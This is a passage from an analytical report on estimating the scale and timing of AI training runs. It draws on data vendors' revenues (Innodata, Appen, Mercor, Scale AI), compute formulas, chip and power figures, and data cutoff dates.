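Innodata, one such vendor, depends heavily on a single customer, which provided about 48% of its revenue in 2024 and 58% in 2025. No other customer reached 10% in either year. Growth rates in Innodata's later announcements imply revenue of roughly $60 million a quarter in 2025, so this customer probably paid it around $140 million that year. American accounting rules require a company to report that it has a customer this large, but not to name the customer. Innodata discloses only that its customers include five of the "Magnificent Seven", a nickname for seven of the largest American technology companies.

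Orders from such customers can grow quickly. In May 2026, Innodata (2026) announced new work for a large technology company that had paid it nothing twelve months earlier. It expected the work to bring in about $51 million that year. In its results for July to September, Innodata (2026) reported that its largest customer had provided less than 5% of revenue a year earlier. The two customers could be the same company.

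Innodata's total revenue rose only 6%, from $90.1 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $95.6 million in the third. In between, its largest customer changed and another large customer began to wind down a programme, but neither change was visible in the total.

Vendors also describe future orders, so their announcements are more timely than most company accounts. Innodata expects more than $20 million in 2027 from a large cloud company that had paid it about $3.1 million over the previous twelve months. In September 2026 it opened a motion-capture studio for training humanoid robots, and it is running pilots with robotics companies and leading AI labs. The pilots are evidence that some of those labs are working on robots. But Innodata tells investors about the pilots to support its share price, and it warns that it may never receive the expected volume of work.

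Google's dealings with two vendors show why an analyst should follow more than one company. Google ended its contract with Appen, an Australian vendor, in March 2024, according to Appen (2025), but it spent about $150 million at Scale AI that year, according to Reuters. Someone who watched only Appen might have concluded that Google was cutting back on human data.

In its 2025 results, Appen cited a volatile American market and uncertainty about when large language-model projects would resume. Appen (2026) reported better results for the first half of 2026, with revenue up 17% from a year earlier and its Chinese business up 80%, so the rest of the company must have grown by less than 17% or shrunk. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing from the lists of content licences, so Appen's results are one of the few places where outsiders can see growing Chinese demand for training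 data. The growth rate alone doesn't show which companies are buying.

Payment dates are a poor guide to when the work took place. One major customer paid Appen $10 million in the first week of January 2025 instead of December 2024. Appen's cash rose by $6.1 million in the first half of 2025, but would have fallen by $3.9 million if the customer had paid on schedule.

Public tenders add little evidence of model training, because private developers don't have to hold them. Governments often do, but a data vendor may still be hard to find in the records. Innodata wins its American federal work through prime contractors, companies that hold the main contract and pass on parts of it. In November 2026 it expected to sign its third such programme, for $5 million a year over five years. A search of the agency's direct contracts would find the prime contractor but might miss Innodata. The contract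 wouldn't prove that the agency was training a model either, since Innodata also offers federal customers evaluation and oversight of existing models.

### Mercor's revenue and what it keeps

Mercor, a private company founded in 2023, publishes no accounts. The best figures come from financial documents that reporters saw for The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of that, or roughly $560 million, came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT.

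The company has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, along with the newer labs Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab. The newer labs' inclusion is more informative, because OpenAI is already known to be training models.

The half-year figure was 70% higher than Mercor's revenue for all of 2025, so the 2025 revenue must have been about $360 million. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of the same documents, mistakenly gives the 70% as growth over the first half of 2025.

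Gross revenue is everything that customers pay. Mercor passes about two-thirds of it to contractors, according to 茄子. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. At those margins, Mercor kept between $166 million and $203 million of its half-year revenue and paid out the remaining $411 million to $448 million.

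Mercor's payments to contractors are a better guide than its gross revenue to how much human work developers are buying. Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. For every $1 billion in gross revenue, direct costs are $730 million at a 27% margin and $440 million at 56%. Gross revenue could therefore rise by about two-thirds without Mercor paying its contractors more in total.

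Many of the larger numbers in the press are run rates, which scale up recent revenue to a full year. Mercor's run rate for June 2026 was $2 billion, which means it took in about $167 million that month. Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile by an investment research firm, estimates that the rate had reached $3 billion by the end of October, and lists this at the top of the page as 2026 revenue. But even if Mercor had earned at that rate from July to December, its revenue for the year would be about $2.1 billion. Sacra's figure for Mercor's run rate at the end of 2025, $760 million, was about twice what the company earned that year.

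Some of the estimates are also inconsistent with each other. Contrary Research gives Mercor an annual revenue run rate of $450 million in October 2025 and daily payouts to contractors of over $1.5 million. Payouts of $1.5 million a day would total about $548 million a year, more than that revenue.

Other vendors' figures have the same problem of comparability:

| Vendor | Amount | What it measures |
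|---|---|---|
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Revenue in 2024, according to Contrary Research |
| Scale AI | $870 million | Revenue in 2024, according to Reuters |
| Mercor | $614 million | Gross revenue from January to June 2026 |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion | Gross run rate for AI training in 2026, according to The Information |
| Innodata | $95.6 million | Revenue from July to September 2026, including software unrelated to AI training |

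Handshake, a job site for graduates that moved into AI training in 2025, had a run rate of $550 million in January 2026. Its growth and Mercor's are good evidence that developers were buying much more expert work than a year earlier. The amounts can't be added to get total spending because they cover different periods, and some are run rates while others are revenue.

Mercor's valuation is a less direct signal of model training. According to EconoTimes' *Mercor’s $20 Billion Valuation Lifts Each Founder’s Estimated Wealth to $4.2 Billion* (2026), a funding round in November 2026 valued the company at $20 billion, twice its valuation a year earlier. The valuation reflects the sales investors expect in future, much of which may have little to do with foundation models. Mercor forecasts that foundation model makers will provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, as it sells more to start-ups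 and large companies in other industries.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of Scale AI for $14.3 billion and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work. Google, Scale's largest customer, had spent $150 million with the company in 2024, about 17% of Scale's revenue, and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days of the news, Reuters reported that Google was preparing to leave and had talked to several of Scale's competitors about taking over much of the work.

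Five people told Reuters that Meta's rivals were afraid of exposing their research priorities and plans. Their fear was reasonable, because customers sent Scale prototypes as well as instructions. A developer that looked through a rival's orders could see which skills it was working on and where its unreleased models failed. This fear may not fully explain Google's move, since Google had been trying to spread its work across more vendors for over a year and was reluctant to fund a competitor. But its plan to move all its key contracts at once came only after Meta's deal.

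The departing customers seem to have moved their work to other vendors, so none of this shows that Google was training less. Handshake's chief executive told Reuters that demand had "tripled overnight", and the head of Labelbox, another competitor, expected hundreds of millions of dollars in new revenue by the end of the year. Both had reason to exaggerate their sales, though Handshake's later growth makes its claim more believable. Two people told Reuters that vendors' contracts allow customers to move quickly, which fits the short notice periods in Innodata's filing.

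OpenAI left Scale for a different reason. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Metz (2025), in *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*, that the company had begun to wind down the work before Meta's investment. Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI wanted more specialised material for models that reason through problems and act as agents. The end of the contract was a sign of a change in OpenAI's training rather than a cutback. Public statements were little help at the time, because OpenAI's finance chief had signalled only days earlier that the company would keep working with Scale.

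Some of the work may have moved from vendors to the AI labs themselves. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Reuters that many labs wanted to hire data labellers directly to keep their data secure. A developer that did so could spend as much on labelling as before, but its spending would no longer appear in any vendor's accounts.

### The breach at Mercor

In late March 2026, attackers planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their programs to AI services. Mercor confirmed that it was among the thousands of companies affected (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data.

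Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), which relied on reporting by WIRED. The Next Web said the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers choose data, instruct annotators and plan their training. Nolan, however, described the claims about customers' datasets and projects as unconfirmed.

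The hackers' account of what they took doesn't settle whether it included project instructions and rubrics. They listed 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, which together make up nearly all of the four terabytes. But instructions and rubrics are plain text, and those for hundreds of projects could fit in a single gigabyte. Lapsus$ also published samples that appeared to include Slack messages and internal support tickets, where people often discuss such instructions.

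Meta's pause is weak evidence that it had given Mercor something worth protecting, because a cautious company might pause work with any supplier that had just been breached. OpenAI, another customer, investigated the breach without stopping its projects.

The pause did not mean that Meta was training less. The company released Muse Spark days after the news and, according to its European summary, was still collecting data in June. Mercor also kept growing. It reached its $2 billion run rate in June, and by July it was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, although Meta had not resumed work with it.

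### What insiders learn

A contractor on the invented lease project knows that some developer wants a model that can read leases, and has seen what the current version gets wrong. The vendor's project manager also knows the developer's name, how many tasks it ordered, when it wants them and how its instructions changed each week. The vendor's executives can compare customers, so if three developers order simulated spreadsheets in the same month, the executives know what several competitors will soon try to offer. Outsiders see only an advertisement for property lawyers and, some months later, the vendor's total revenue.

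Scale AI sued Mercor, another data vendor, in September 2025, alleging that a former Scale employee had downloaded confidential documents about customer strategy before joining Mercor. Scale later dropped the case, so no court ruled on the claim.

People can also become insiders by applying for the work. Sacra cites a Forbes report about suspected North Korean contractors in Mercor's network. The contractors may only have wanted the wages, but a government or competitor could place people on projects this way to read the tasks. A single Mercor project can have more than 5,000 contractors, which makes thorough vetting hard.

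Even the vendor can't tell how large the developer's training run is, because the developer decides how many times its model attempts each task. The vendor's invoice for 1,000 tasks is the same whether the model attempts each one 16 times (16,000 attempts in total) or 1,000 times (a million). An order for tasks about leases is still good evidence that the developer wants a model to understand leases, because the tasks are of little use for anything else.

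Spending is also a poor measure of the size of a training run, because it depends on whose time the developer is buying. An hour of a dermatologist's work can cost more than five times as much as an hour of captioning videos, without requiring any more computation. Most pre-training text comes from people who weren't hired by a data vendor, so a developer could double the size of its pre-training run without hiring more contractors.

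## Estimating the scale of training

The scale of a training run usually means the amount of computation it uses, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). A simple formula relates computation to the amount of text, so an analyst can try to estimate one from the other.

### From tokens to computation

For a model with N parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D training tokens, pre-training takes a computation C of about

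C = 6ND

Researchers routinely use this approximation, for example in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). Predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more FLOP per parameter. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters.

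Developers often keep N secret, but an outsider can guess the ratio of tokens to parameters, r = D/N. Replacing N with D/r gives

C = 6D²/r, or D = √(Cr/6)

The usual guess for r is 20. It comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained models of many sizes on different amounts of text for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They described a model's prediction error, or loss, as

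L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that remains however large the model and dataset become. The other two terms shrink as N and D grow, but with C fixed, a larger N means a smaller D. The loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. In experiments, α and β are nearly equal, so this condition reduces to r = D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), and the best ratio barely depends on the budget. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A when α is about 0.35.

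Other experiments give somewhat different ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a best ratio of 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, while the small models in *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) did about equally well at ratios from 20 to 40. Developers also exceed the best ratio on purpose, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. *Power Lines* (2025) calls such models overtrained. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

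Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists models that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its figure for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With 405 billion parameters, that implies 15.6 trillion tokens and a ratio of 39. For xAI's Grok-3, Epoch estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the hardware, the training time and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk. The formula turns this into a different dataset for each value of r:

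| r | Tokens | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| 20 | 39 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| 40 | 55 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 100 | 88 trillion | 0.9 trillion |

These rows only illustrate the formula, since xAI may have chosen any ratio. They also assume that all the computation went into pre-training.

Estimating computation from the size of a dataset, as one must when using data signals, magnifies errors. Overestimating the dataset fivefold leads to a 25-fold overestimate of the computation. In the other direction, guessing an r five times too high leads to overestimating the dataset by a factor of only 2.2, the square root of five.

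### From crawled pages to tokens

An analyst who wants to start from crawling needs four numbers:

D = pages × tokens per page × share kept × passes

The share kept is the fraction of text left after removing duplicates and low-quality text, and the passes are the number of times the developer trains on the text that is left. Suppose a crawler has collected 50 billion pages of 1,000 tokens each, or 50 trillion tokens. The last column assumes r = 20.

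| Share kept | Passes | Training tokens | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10% | 2 | 10 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 30% | 4 | 60 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

The crawler leaves the same lines in server logs in all three cases, but the number of training tokens varies thirtyfold. Computation depends on the square of that number, so it varies 900-fold.

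Open datasets narrow this range a little. The research project DataComp-LM (2024) started with 200 billion Common Crawl documents containing 240 trillion tokens, or about 1,200 per document. It kept 3.8 trillion tokens, or 1.6%. For FineWeb, Hugging Face kept 15 trillion tokens from the same archive, about four times as many. FineWeb included some newer crawls, but most of the difference came from its looser filters.

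*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff et al., 2023) found that a model learns almost as much from repeated text as from new text for up to four passes, after which the benefit fades. One pass over DataComp-LM's selection is 3.8 trillion tokens, and four passes over FineWeb are 60 trillion. That is a 16-fold range in tokens and about a 250-fold range in computation, not counting uncertainty about r.

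It also assumes that the analyst knows how many pages the developer has. Cloudflare publishes each crawler's share of requests but not a count of distinct pages, and a crawler that checks a news site's front page every hour makes 24 requests a day for one page. The developer may also have pages from old crawls, which recent logs would not show.

The total amount of public text sets a loose upper limit on the number of training tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimates that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text suitable for training, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The 39 trillion and 88 trillion tokens in the Grok-3 illustration would be 13% and 29% of the central estimate, so the limit rules out neither. A developer could also exceed the limit by training on the same text more than once or on text written by models.

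The European summaries of training data give a minimum for training computation instead. A developer in the top band has more than 10 trillion tokens of text. If it trains a model on all of them once, the computation is at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at r = 20 tokens per parameter, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP at r = 100.

### Why licences say little about volume

Licensed text is a tiny part of a large dataset. A newspaper archive of 5 million articles, at 1,000 tokens each, has 5 billion tokens, or about 0.013% of a 39-trillion-token dataset. A developer would need 780 such archives to supply a tenth of the total. Developers may repeat good text more often than ordinary web pages, but even ten passes over the archive would raise its share to only about 0.13%.

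The price of a licence doesn't help to estimate the size of a dataset either. HarperCollins received $5,000 per book for the training licence described earlier. If a book has 100,000 tokens, that is 5 cents a token, and 39 trillion tokens at that price would cost almost $2 trillion. Nobody could pay that, so the book price can't apply to most of a dataset. Developers copy most of their data from the web without paying the owners.

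Publishers' fees for whole archives are no easier to convert into amounts of text. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list OpenAI's agreement with the magazine publisher Dotdash Meredith at $16 million a year, about a third of what OpenAI reportedly pays News Corp. These fees cover the right to use the text, any exclusivity, and access to articles while they are still news, so a fee three times as large doesn't imply three times as much text. A thousand new articles a day, at 1,000 tokens each, would add only 365 million tokens in a year, which hardly matters to pre-training.

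### From contractors' pay to hours and tasks

Mercor's accounts allow a rough estimate of the amount of human work. Its direct costs for the first half of 2026 were between $411 million and $448 million. If all of that was contractors' pay, and the average rate was between $45 an hour (the advertised maximum for a video editor) and $150 (the maximum for a poet), contractors worked between 2.7 million and 10 million hours, equivalent to 2,600 to 9,600 people working full time for six months.

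Those hours produce very little text by the standards of pre-training. At 1,000 tokens an hour, even 10 million hours would give 10 billion tokens, as much as two of the newspaper archives above. This human data affects computation mainly through reinforcement learning, where a model may write millions of tokens in response to a single human-made task.

Spending can be converted into tasks instead of hours. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at RL environment start-ups and AI labs and found that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. Developers of foundation models paid Mercor about $560 million in the half-year, which would have bought between 280,000 and 2.8 million RL tasks if they had spent it all on them. The true number must be lower because Mercor also sells ordinary graded answers and test material, but nobody outside the company knows how much lower.

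Exclusivity further distorts the estimate. Two founders of start-ups that sell environments told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones. A developer could therefore spend $5 million on 1,000 exclusive tasks while a competitor spent about $1 million on 1,000 similar non-exclusive ones, and both could do the same training.

### Computation per reinforcement-learning task

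The computation for reinforcement learning is approximately

tasks × passes × attempts × tokens × 8N

Here, "attempts" means the number of attempts at each task in each pass, and "tokens" means the number of tokens in one attempt. Generating each token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N. The total of 8N is rough because developers may discard some attempts without training on them, which lowers it, or use a second large model as the grader, which raises it.

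Models attempt each task many times because they learn nothing from it if every attempt receives the same score. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to solve a new task at least 2% to 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% success rate, the chance of at least one success is 73% with 64 attempts and 92% with 128. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts, so the number of passes over a task depends partly on how quickly the model improves.

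Attempts have also become longer. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate that a typical attempt at a problem from SWE-bench Verified, an older coding test, uses about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, attempts at the newest training tasks already averaged about 100,000 tokens, and they expected the average to reach half a million within a year.

Suppose an informant reports that a developer bought exactly 100,000 tasks. The ranges below for attempts and tokens come from these two sources, and the ranges for passes and model size are assumptions.

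| Factor | Low | High | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 1 | 5 | 5 times |
| Attempts per task | 64 | 128 | 2 times |
| Tokens per attempt | 20,000 | 500,000 | 25 times |
| Active parameters | 50 billion | 500 billion | 10 times |
| Total computation | 5.1 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2,500 times |

The low result is about one nine-thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok-3, and the high one is more than a quarter of it. Knowing the exact number of tasks is therefore not enough to tell whether the reinforcement learning was a small addition to pre-training or a major part of the project.

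The estimate depends most on the length of an attempt. Tasks that involve hours of work in a simulated office produce much longer attempts than mathematics problems, so the type of task in an order is a better guide to computation than the number of tasks. A contractor who has seen the model's full attempts could estimate their length much more precisely, but it can't be inferred from the vendor's revenue.

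Erdil and colleagues also estimated the computing cost per task. They multiplied 64 attempts by 500,000 tokens and by Grok 4's customer price of $15 per million output tokens, which gives $480 per task for one training run. Using each task five times across research and production runs brings the total to $2,400. Because that total covers several runs, it overstates the cost per task of any single run.

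The customer price is a reasonable measure of the sales a developer gives up if its chips are fully booked, but it overstates the cost of computation because it includes the developer's profit. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, the same 32 million tokens take 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If it achieves a tenth of that, which is plausible when much of the work is writing text, the job takes 71 chip-hours. At Epoch AI's rental price of roughly $2 an hour, that comes to about $140, less than a third of the $480 customer price, though a larger model would close the gap.

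### Human-data spending compared with compute spending

Erdil and colleagues give the best reason to think that human-data spending could indicate the scale of reinforcement learning (RL), though they sell RL environments through their company, Mechanize, and have an interest in arguing that developers should pay more for them. They see data and computation as complements, since a developer that spends $2,400 on computation for a task would waste much of it if the task were a bad one that cost $100. They therefore predicted that spending on each would rise in proportion. If the ratio of computation spending to data spending were stable, an outsider could multiply vendors' revenue by it to estimate spending on computation.

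The ratio of computation cost to task price doesn't look stable enough to estimate the scale of training. Developers pay $200 to $2,000 per task, so if computation costs $2,400 per task, the ratio is between 1.2 and 12. At the lower estimate of $700 for five runs, or $140 each, it is between 0.35 and 3.5.

Company-wide figures show only that developers spend much more on computing than on human data. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Anthropic's later IPO filing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. If Anthropic spent $500 million on RL environments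 in that half-year, that was about 8% of the $5.93 billion. The $560 million that Mercor received from all developers of foundation models equals about 9% of it. Barber and Denain also cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026.

The growth rates are closer to what Erdil and colleagues predicted. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3.4 times its half-year average in 2025. Anthropic's spending on training, research and internal use was about five times the level a year earlier. But part of Mercor's growth came from customers who left Scale AI, and Anthropic is only one of Mercor's customers. Some of the new computing also went to experiments or to staff using Claude, neither of which requires more tasks from a vendor.

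The accounts contain little detail about spending on data. Epoch AI has broken down spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing, staff and "other", with no separate category for data. Vendors' revenue can be uncertain too. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, puts Scale AI's 2024 revenue above $1.4 billion, at least 60% more than the $870 million that Reuters reported. An error in the revenue figure would carry through every later step of an estimate.

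### Estimates from chips and power

Chips give a more direct route to computation:

C = chips × seconds × maximum speed × utilisation

Epoch estimates that xAI trained Grok 4 with 246 million hours of H100 chip time. If the chips achieved 30% to 50% of their maximum speed, a share known as utilisation, training took between 2.7 × 10²⁶ and 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The high figure is less than twice the low one, but the number of hours is much less certain than the utilisation, because Epoch scaled it up from Grok 3 using statements by xAI that Epoch calls "often vague".

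Epoch then estimated the electricity used. Each H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch multiplied this by 2.03 for other equipment such as network switches, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by about three-quarters because chips seldom draw their maximum. For 246 million chip-hours, the total is about 310 gigawatt-hours. An inspector could work backwards from a data centre's meter readings to estimate chip-hours, and could check most of these factors by looking at the equipment. Inspectors have no comparable way to check how much of a web crawl a developer kept.

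Some developers disclose their power capacity themselves. OpenAI reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains, Epoch converts the capacity added each year into chips by assuming that OpenAI acquired roughly the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the results for five developers in December 2025, in units equivalent to one H100:

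| Developer | Central estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000 to 2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000 to 2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000 to 1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000 to 1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000 to 700,000 |

Meta's interval is the widest, with an upper bound 2.7 times its lower bound. Epoch says its estimates for Meta and Google DeepMind are uncertain mainly because it does not know how their parent companies divide chips between the AI labs and other work.

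These estimates cover everything a developer does with its chips, so they set an upper limit on the size of a training run but don't measure it. OpenAI split its 2025 computing roughly evenly between R&D and serving users, and Epoch found that most of OpenAI's 2024 R&D computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. Anthropic describes its computing as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how it decides the split.

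At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's whole fleet could perform about 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If half the fleet did research and a single run took between 10% and 50% of that half, the run would use between 2.7 × 10²⁶ and 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. This range is fivefold, compared with 250-fold for the estimate from crawled text, but it rests on a generous guess about how OpenAI divides its chips.

After a model's release, analysts can also estimate how much computation was used to train it from its test scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose training computation was known, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The largest error it lists is for DeepSeek-V2, where the estimate was 4.6 times too high. Epoch doesn't apply the method to reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, because they use extra computation when they answer, so the method is less useful for recent systems.

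### Combining several weak signals

Analysts could combine crawler traffic with licences, contractors' pay and job advertisements, which also carry some information about the scale of training. The average of several poor estimates can be much more accurate than any one of them.

That is true when the errors are independent. Suppose an analyst has four estimates of the same training run, each with a 250-fold range. Because the errors multiply, it makes sense to average the logarithms. If ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of the n estimates, averaging multiplies the width of the range, on a logarithmic scale, by

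√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Combining four independent estimates (ρ = 0) halves the width of the range on a log scale, from 250-fold to 16-fold. If the estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the range is still about 80-fold, and adding more estimates of the same kind would never bring it below 50-fold.

Estimates based on different data signals can share the same errors. If a developer trains a small model on an unusually large amount of text, an analyst who assumes r = 20 will overestimate the model's size. The estimates from crawling and from reinforcement learning will then both be too high and will appear to confirm each other. A well-funded developer may also crawl more, sign more licences and hire more contractors without increasing the size of any particular training run. News reports that repeat the same leaked revenue figure are not independent either.

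Evidence is more useful when it concerns a factor that the other signals don't constrain. If a leak revealed the number of active parameters, the analyst could use C = 6ND directly and would no longer need to guess r. The 16-fold range in tokens would then produce a 16-fold range in computation instead of a 250-fold one, which is as much improvement as four independent estimates from data would give.

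The errors in the chip and data estimates are mostly independent, since a wrong guess about filtering doesn't affect an estimate of utilisation. But the chip estimate is so much more precise that combining it with the data estimate barely narrows the range. If the fivefold range for chips and the 250-fold range for data represent the same level of confidence, the best weighted average of the two has a range of about 4.7-fold.

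## Estimating when a model is trained

To date a training run from data signals, an analyst needs to know how long developers wait between collecting data and training on it, and between training a model and releasing it.

### From data cutoff to release

A model's data cutoff is the date after which its training data includes little or no material. Between that date and the release, developers filter the data, run trials on small models, and pre-train, post-train and test the model.

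OpenAI published enough about GPT-4 to date most of these steps. According to its technical report and system card, most of the pre-training data cut off in September 2021, and the model finished training in August 2022. OpenAI released it in March 2023. About 11 months passed between the cutoff and the end of training, and another seven before the release.

Developers now rarely say when they trained a model, so outsiders usually know only its data cutoff and release date. The dates below come from the developers' model documentation and, for the two 2026 models, from their European summaries of training data. The gap between cutoff and release is measured from the end of the stated cutoff month.

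| Model | Data up to | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | August 2024 | April 5, 2025 | 7 months |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | March 2025 | May 22, 2025 | Under 2 months |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | September 2024 | August 7, 2025 | 10 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | January 2025 | November 18, 2025 | Over 9 months |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | July 2026 | July 23, 2026 | Under 1 month |
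| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | May 2026 | September 3, 2026 | 3 months |

The gaps range from less than a month to ten months, but the dates don't all mark the same event. The European summaries give the date crawling ended, and that crawling may have collected pages for post-training or later updates. Pre-training a model the size of Opus 5 takes months, so Anthropic can't have used pages from July 2026 throughout its pre-training. Without the two 2026 models, the gaps still range from under two months to ten months.

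Even an exact cutoff and release date leave the start of pre-training uncertain. Suppose that OpenAI pre-trained GPT-5 for three months and needed at least two more for post-training and testing. It could then have started at any time from October 2024 to early March 2025. (The durations are assumptions.)

A shared cutoff also doesn't mean that two models were trained at the same time. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for both Gemini 2.5 Pro, first released in March 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro, released eight months later. Google's model card describes Gemini 3 Pro as a new model, not a modified version of an earlier one.

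### Why most of the data is older than the cutoff

In *Dated Data* (2024), Cheng, Marone and colleagues tested whether models' knowledge matches their stated cutoffs. They collected versions of the same Wikipedia articles from successive months and measured how well each model predicted the text of each version. They took the month whose version a model predicted best as its effective cutoff for Wikipedia. This was often earlier than the developer's stated cutoff.

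"Dated Data" (Cheng et al., 2024) identifies two reasons a model's knowledge can be older than its stated cutoff date. New releases of Common Crawl contain a lot of old text, because the crawler revisits pages that haven't changed and finds old articles copied onto other sites. Developers also fail to remove many near-duplicates. If twenty sites hold slightly different copies of the 2019 version of a Wikipedia article and only Wikipedia has the 2023 version, the model sees the older text twenty times as often.

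Training data also contains relatively little about the most recent events. People keep writing about an election for years, so a dataset collected a month afterwards contains only a small part of what they will eventually write. Anthropic accounts for this by giving two dates in its documentation. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data runs to July 2025, but the model's knowledge is most reliable only up to January 2025. An analyst who estimated the cutoff by testing the model on recent events could place it six months too early.

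### The crawling peaks of 2024 and 2025

If developers crawled heavily just before each large training run, crawl traffic could give advance notice. Cloudflare tracked AI and search crawlers on a fixed set of customers' sites and found that traffic peaked in November 2024 and in March and April 2025. Traffic in April 2025 was 32% higher than in May 2024, the first full month with comparable data. Cloudflare called this year-on-year growth, but the gap is eleven months. In June 2025, traffic was 24% higher than a year earlier, and in July it was 4% higher.

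The spring peak came from Google. Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025) gives Googlebot 30% of this traffic in May 2024 and reports that its crawling peaked in April 2025 at 145% above its May 2024 level. If all crawling in May 2024 is set to 100, Googlebot rose from 30 to about 74 by April while the total rose to 132, so all the other crawlers together must have fallen from 70 to about 58. Googlebot also accounts for the whole decline the following month, when its crawling dropped by about 15 and the total by 14.

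Google can't have used many of those pages to pre-train Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro if both models' data ended in January 2025. It may have wanted them for a later model, or for its search products. Cloudflare noted that in March 2025 Google put a newer Gemini model into AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, extended them to more European countries, and began testing AI Mode, a conversational form of search. But Googlebot's traffic fell in late May, just as Google launched AI Mode across the United States, and Cloudflare warned that the timing might be a coincidence. The search explanation was also matched to the traffic after the event.

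Cloudflare suggested that the November peak was seasonal. People spend more time online in November, partly to shop, and crawler traffic had followed the same pattern as human traffic, with a low in August and September. The comparable data covers only one November, so it can't show whether the peak recurs every year. No known training run explains either peak. Meta and OpenAI had already passed their cutoffs for Llama 4 and GPT-5 by that November. Anthropic and Google could have used pages from November for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they could equally have used pages from any earlier month.

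Some of the growth in crawling may reflect a rise in overall internet traffic. Crawling on the fixed set of sites grew by 18% in the year to May 2025, and Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Report* puts the growth of all internet traffic during 2025 at 19%. Repeat visits to the same pages may also account for some of the growth.

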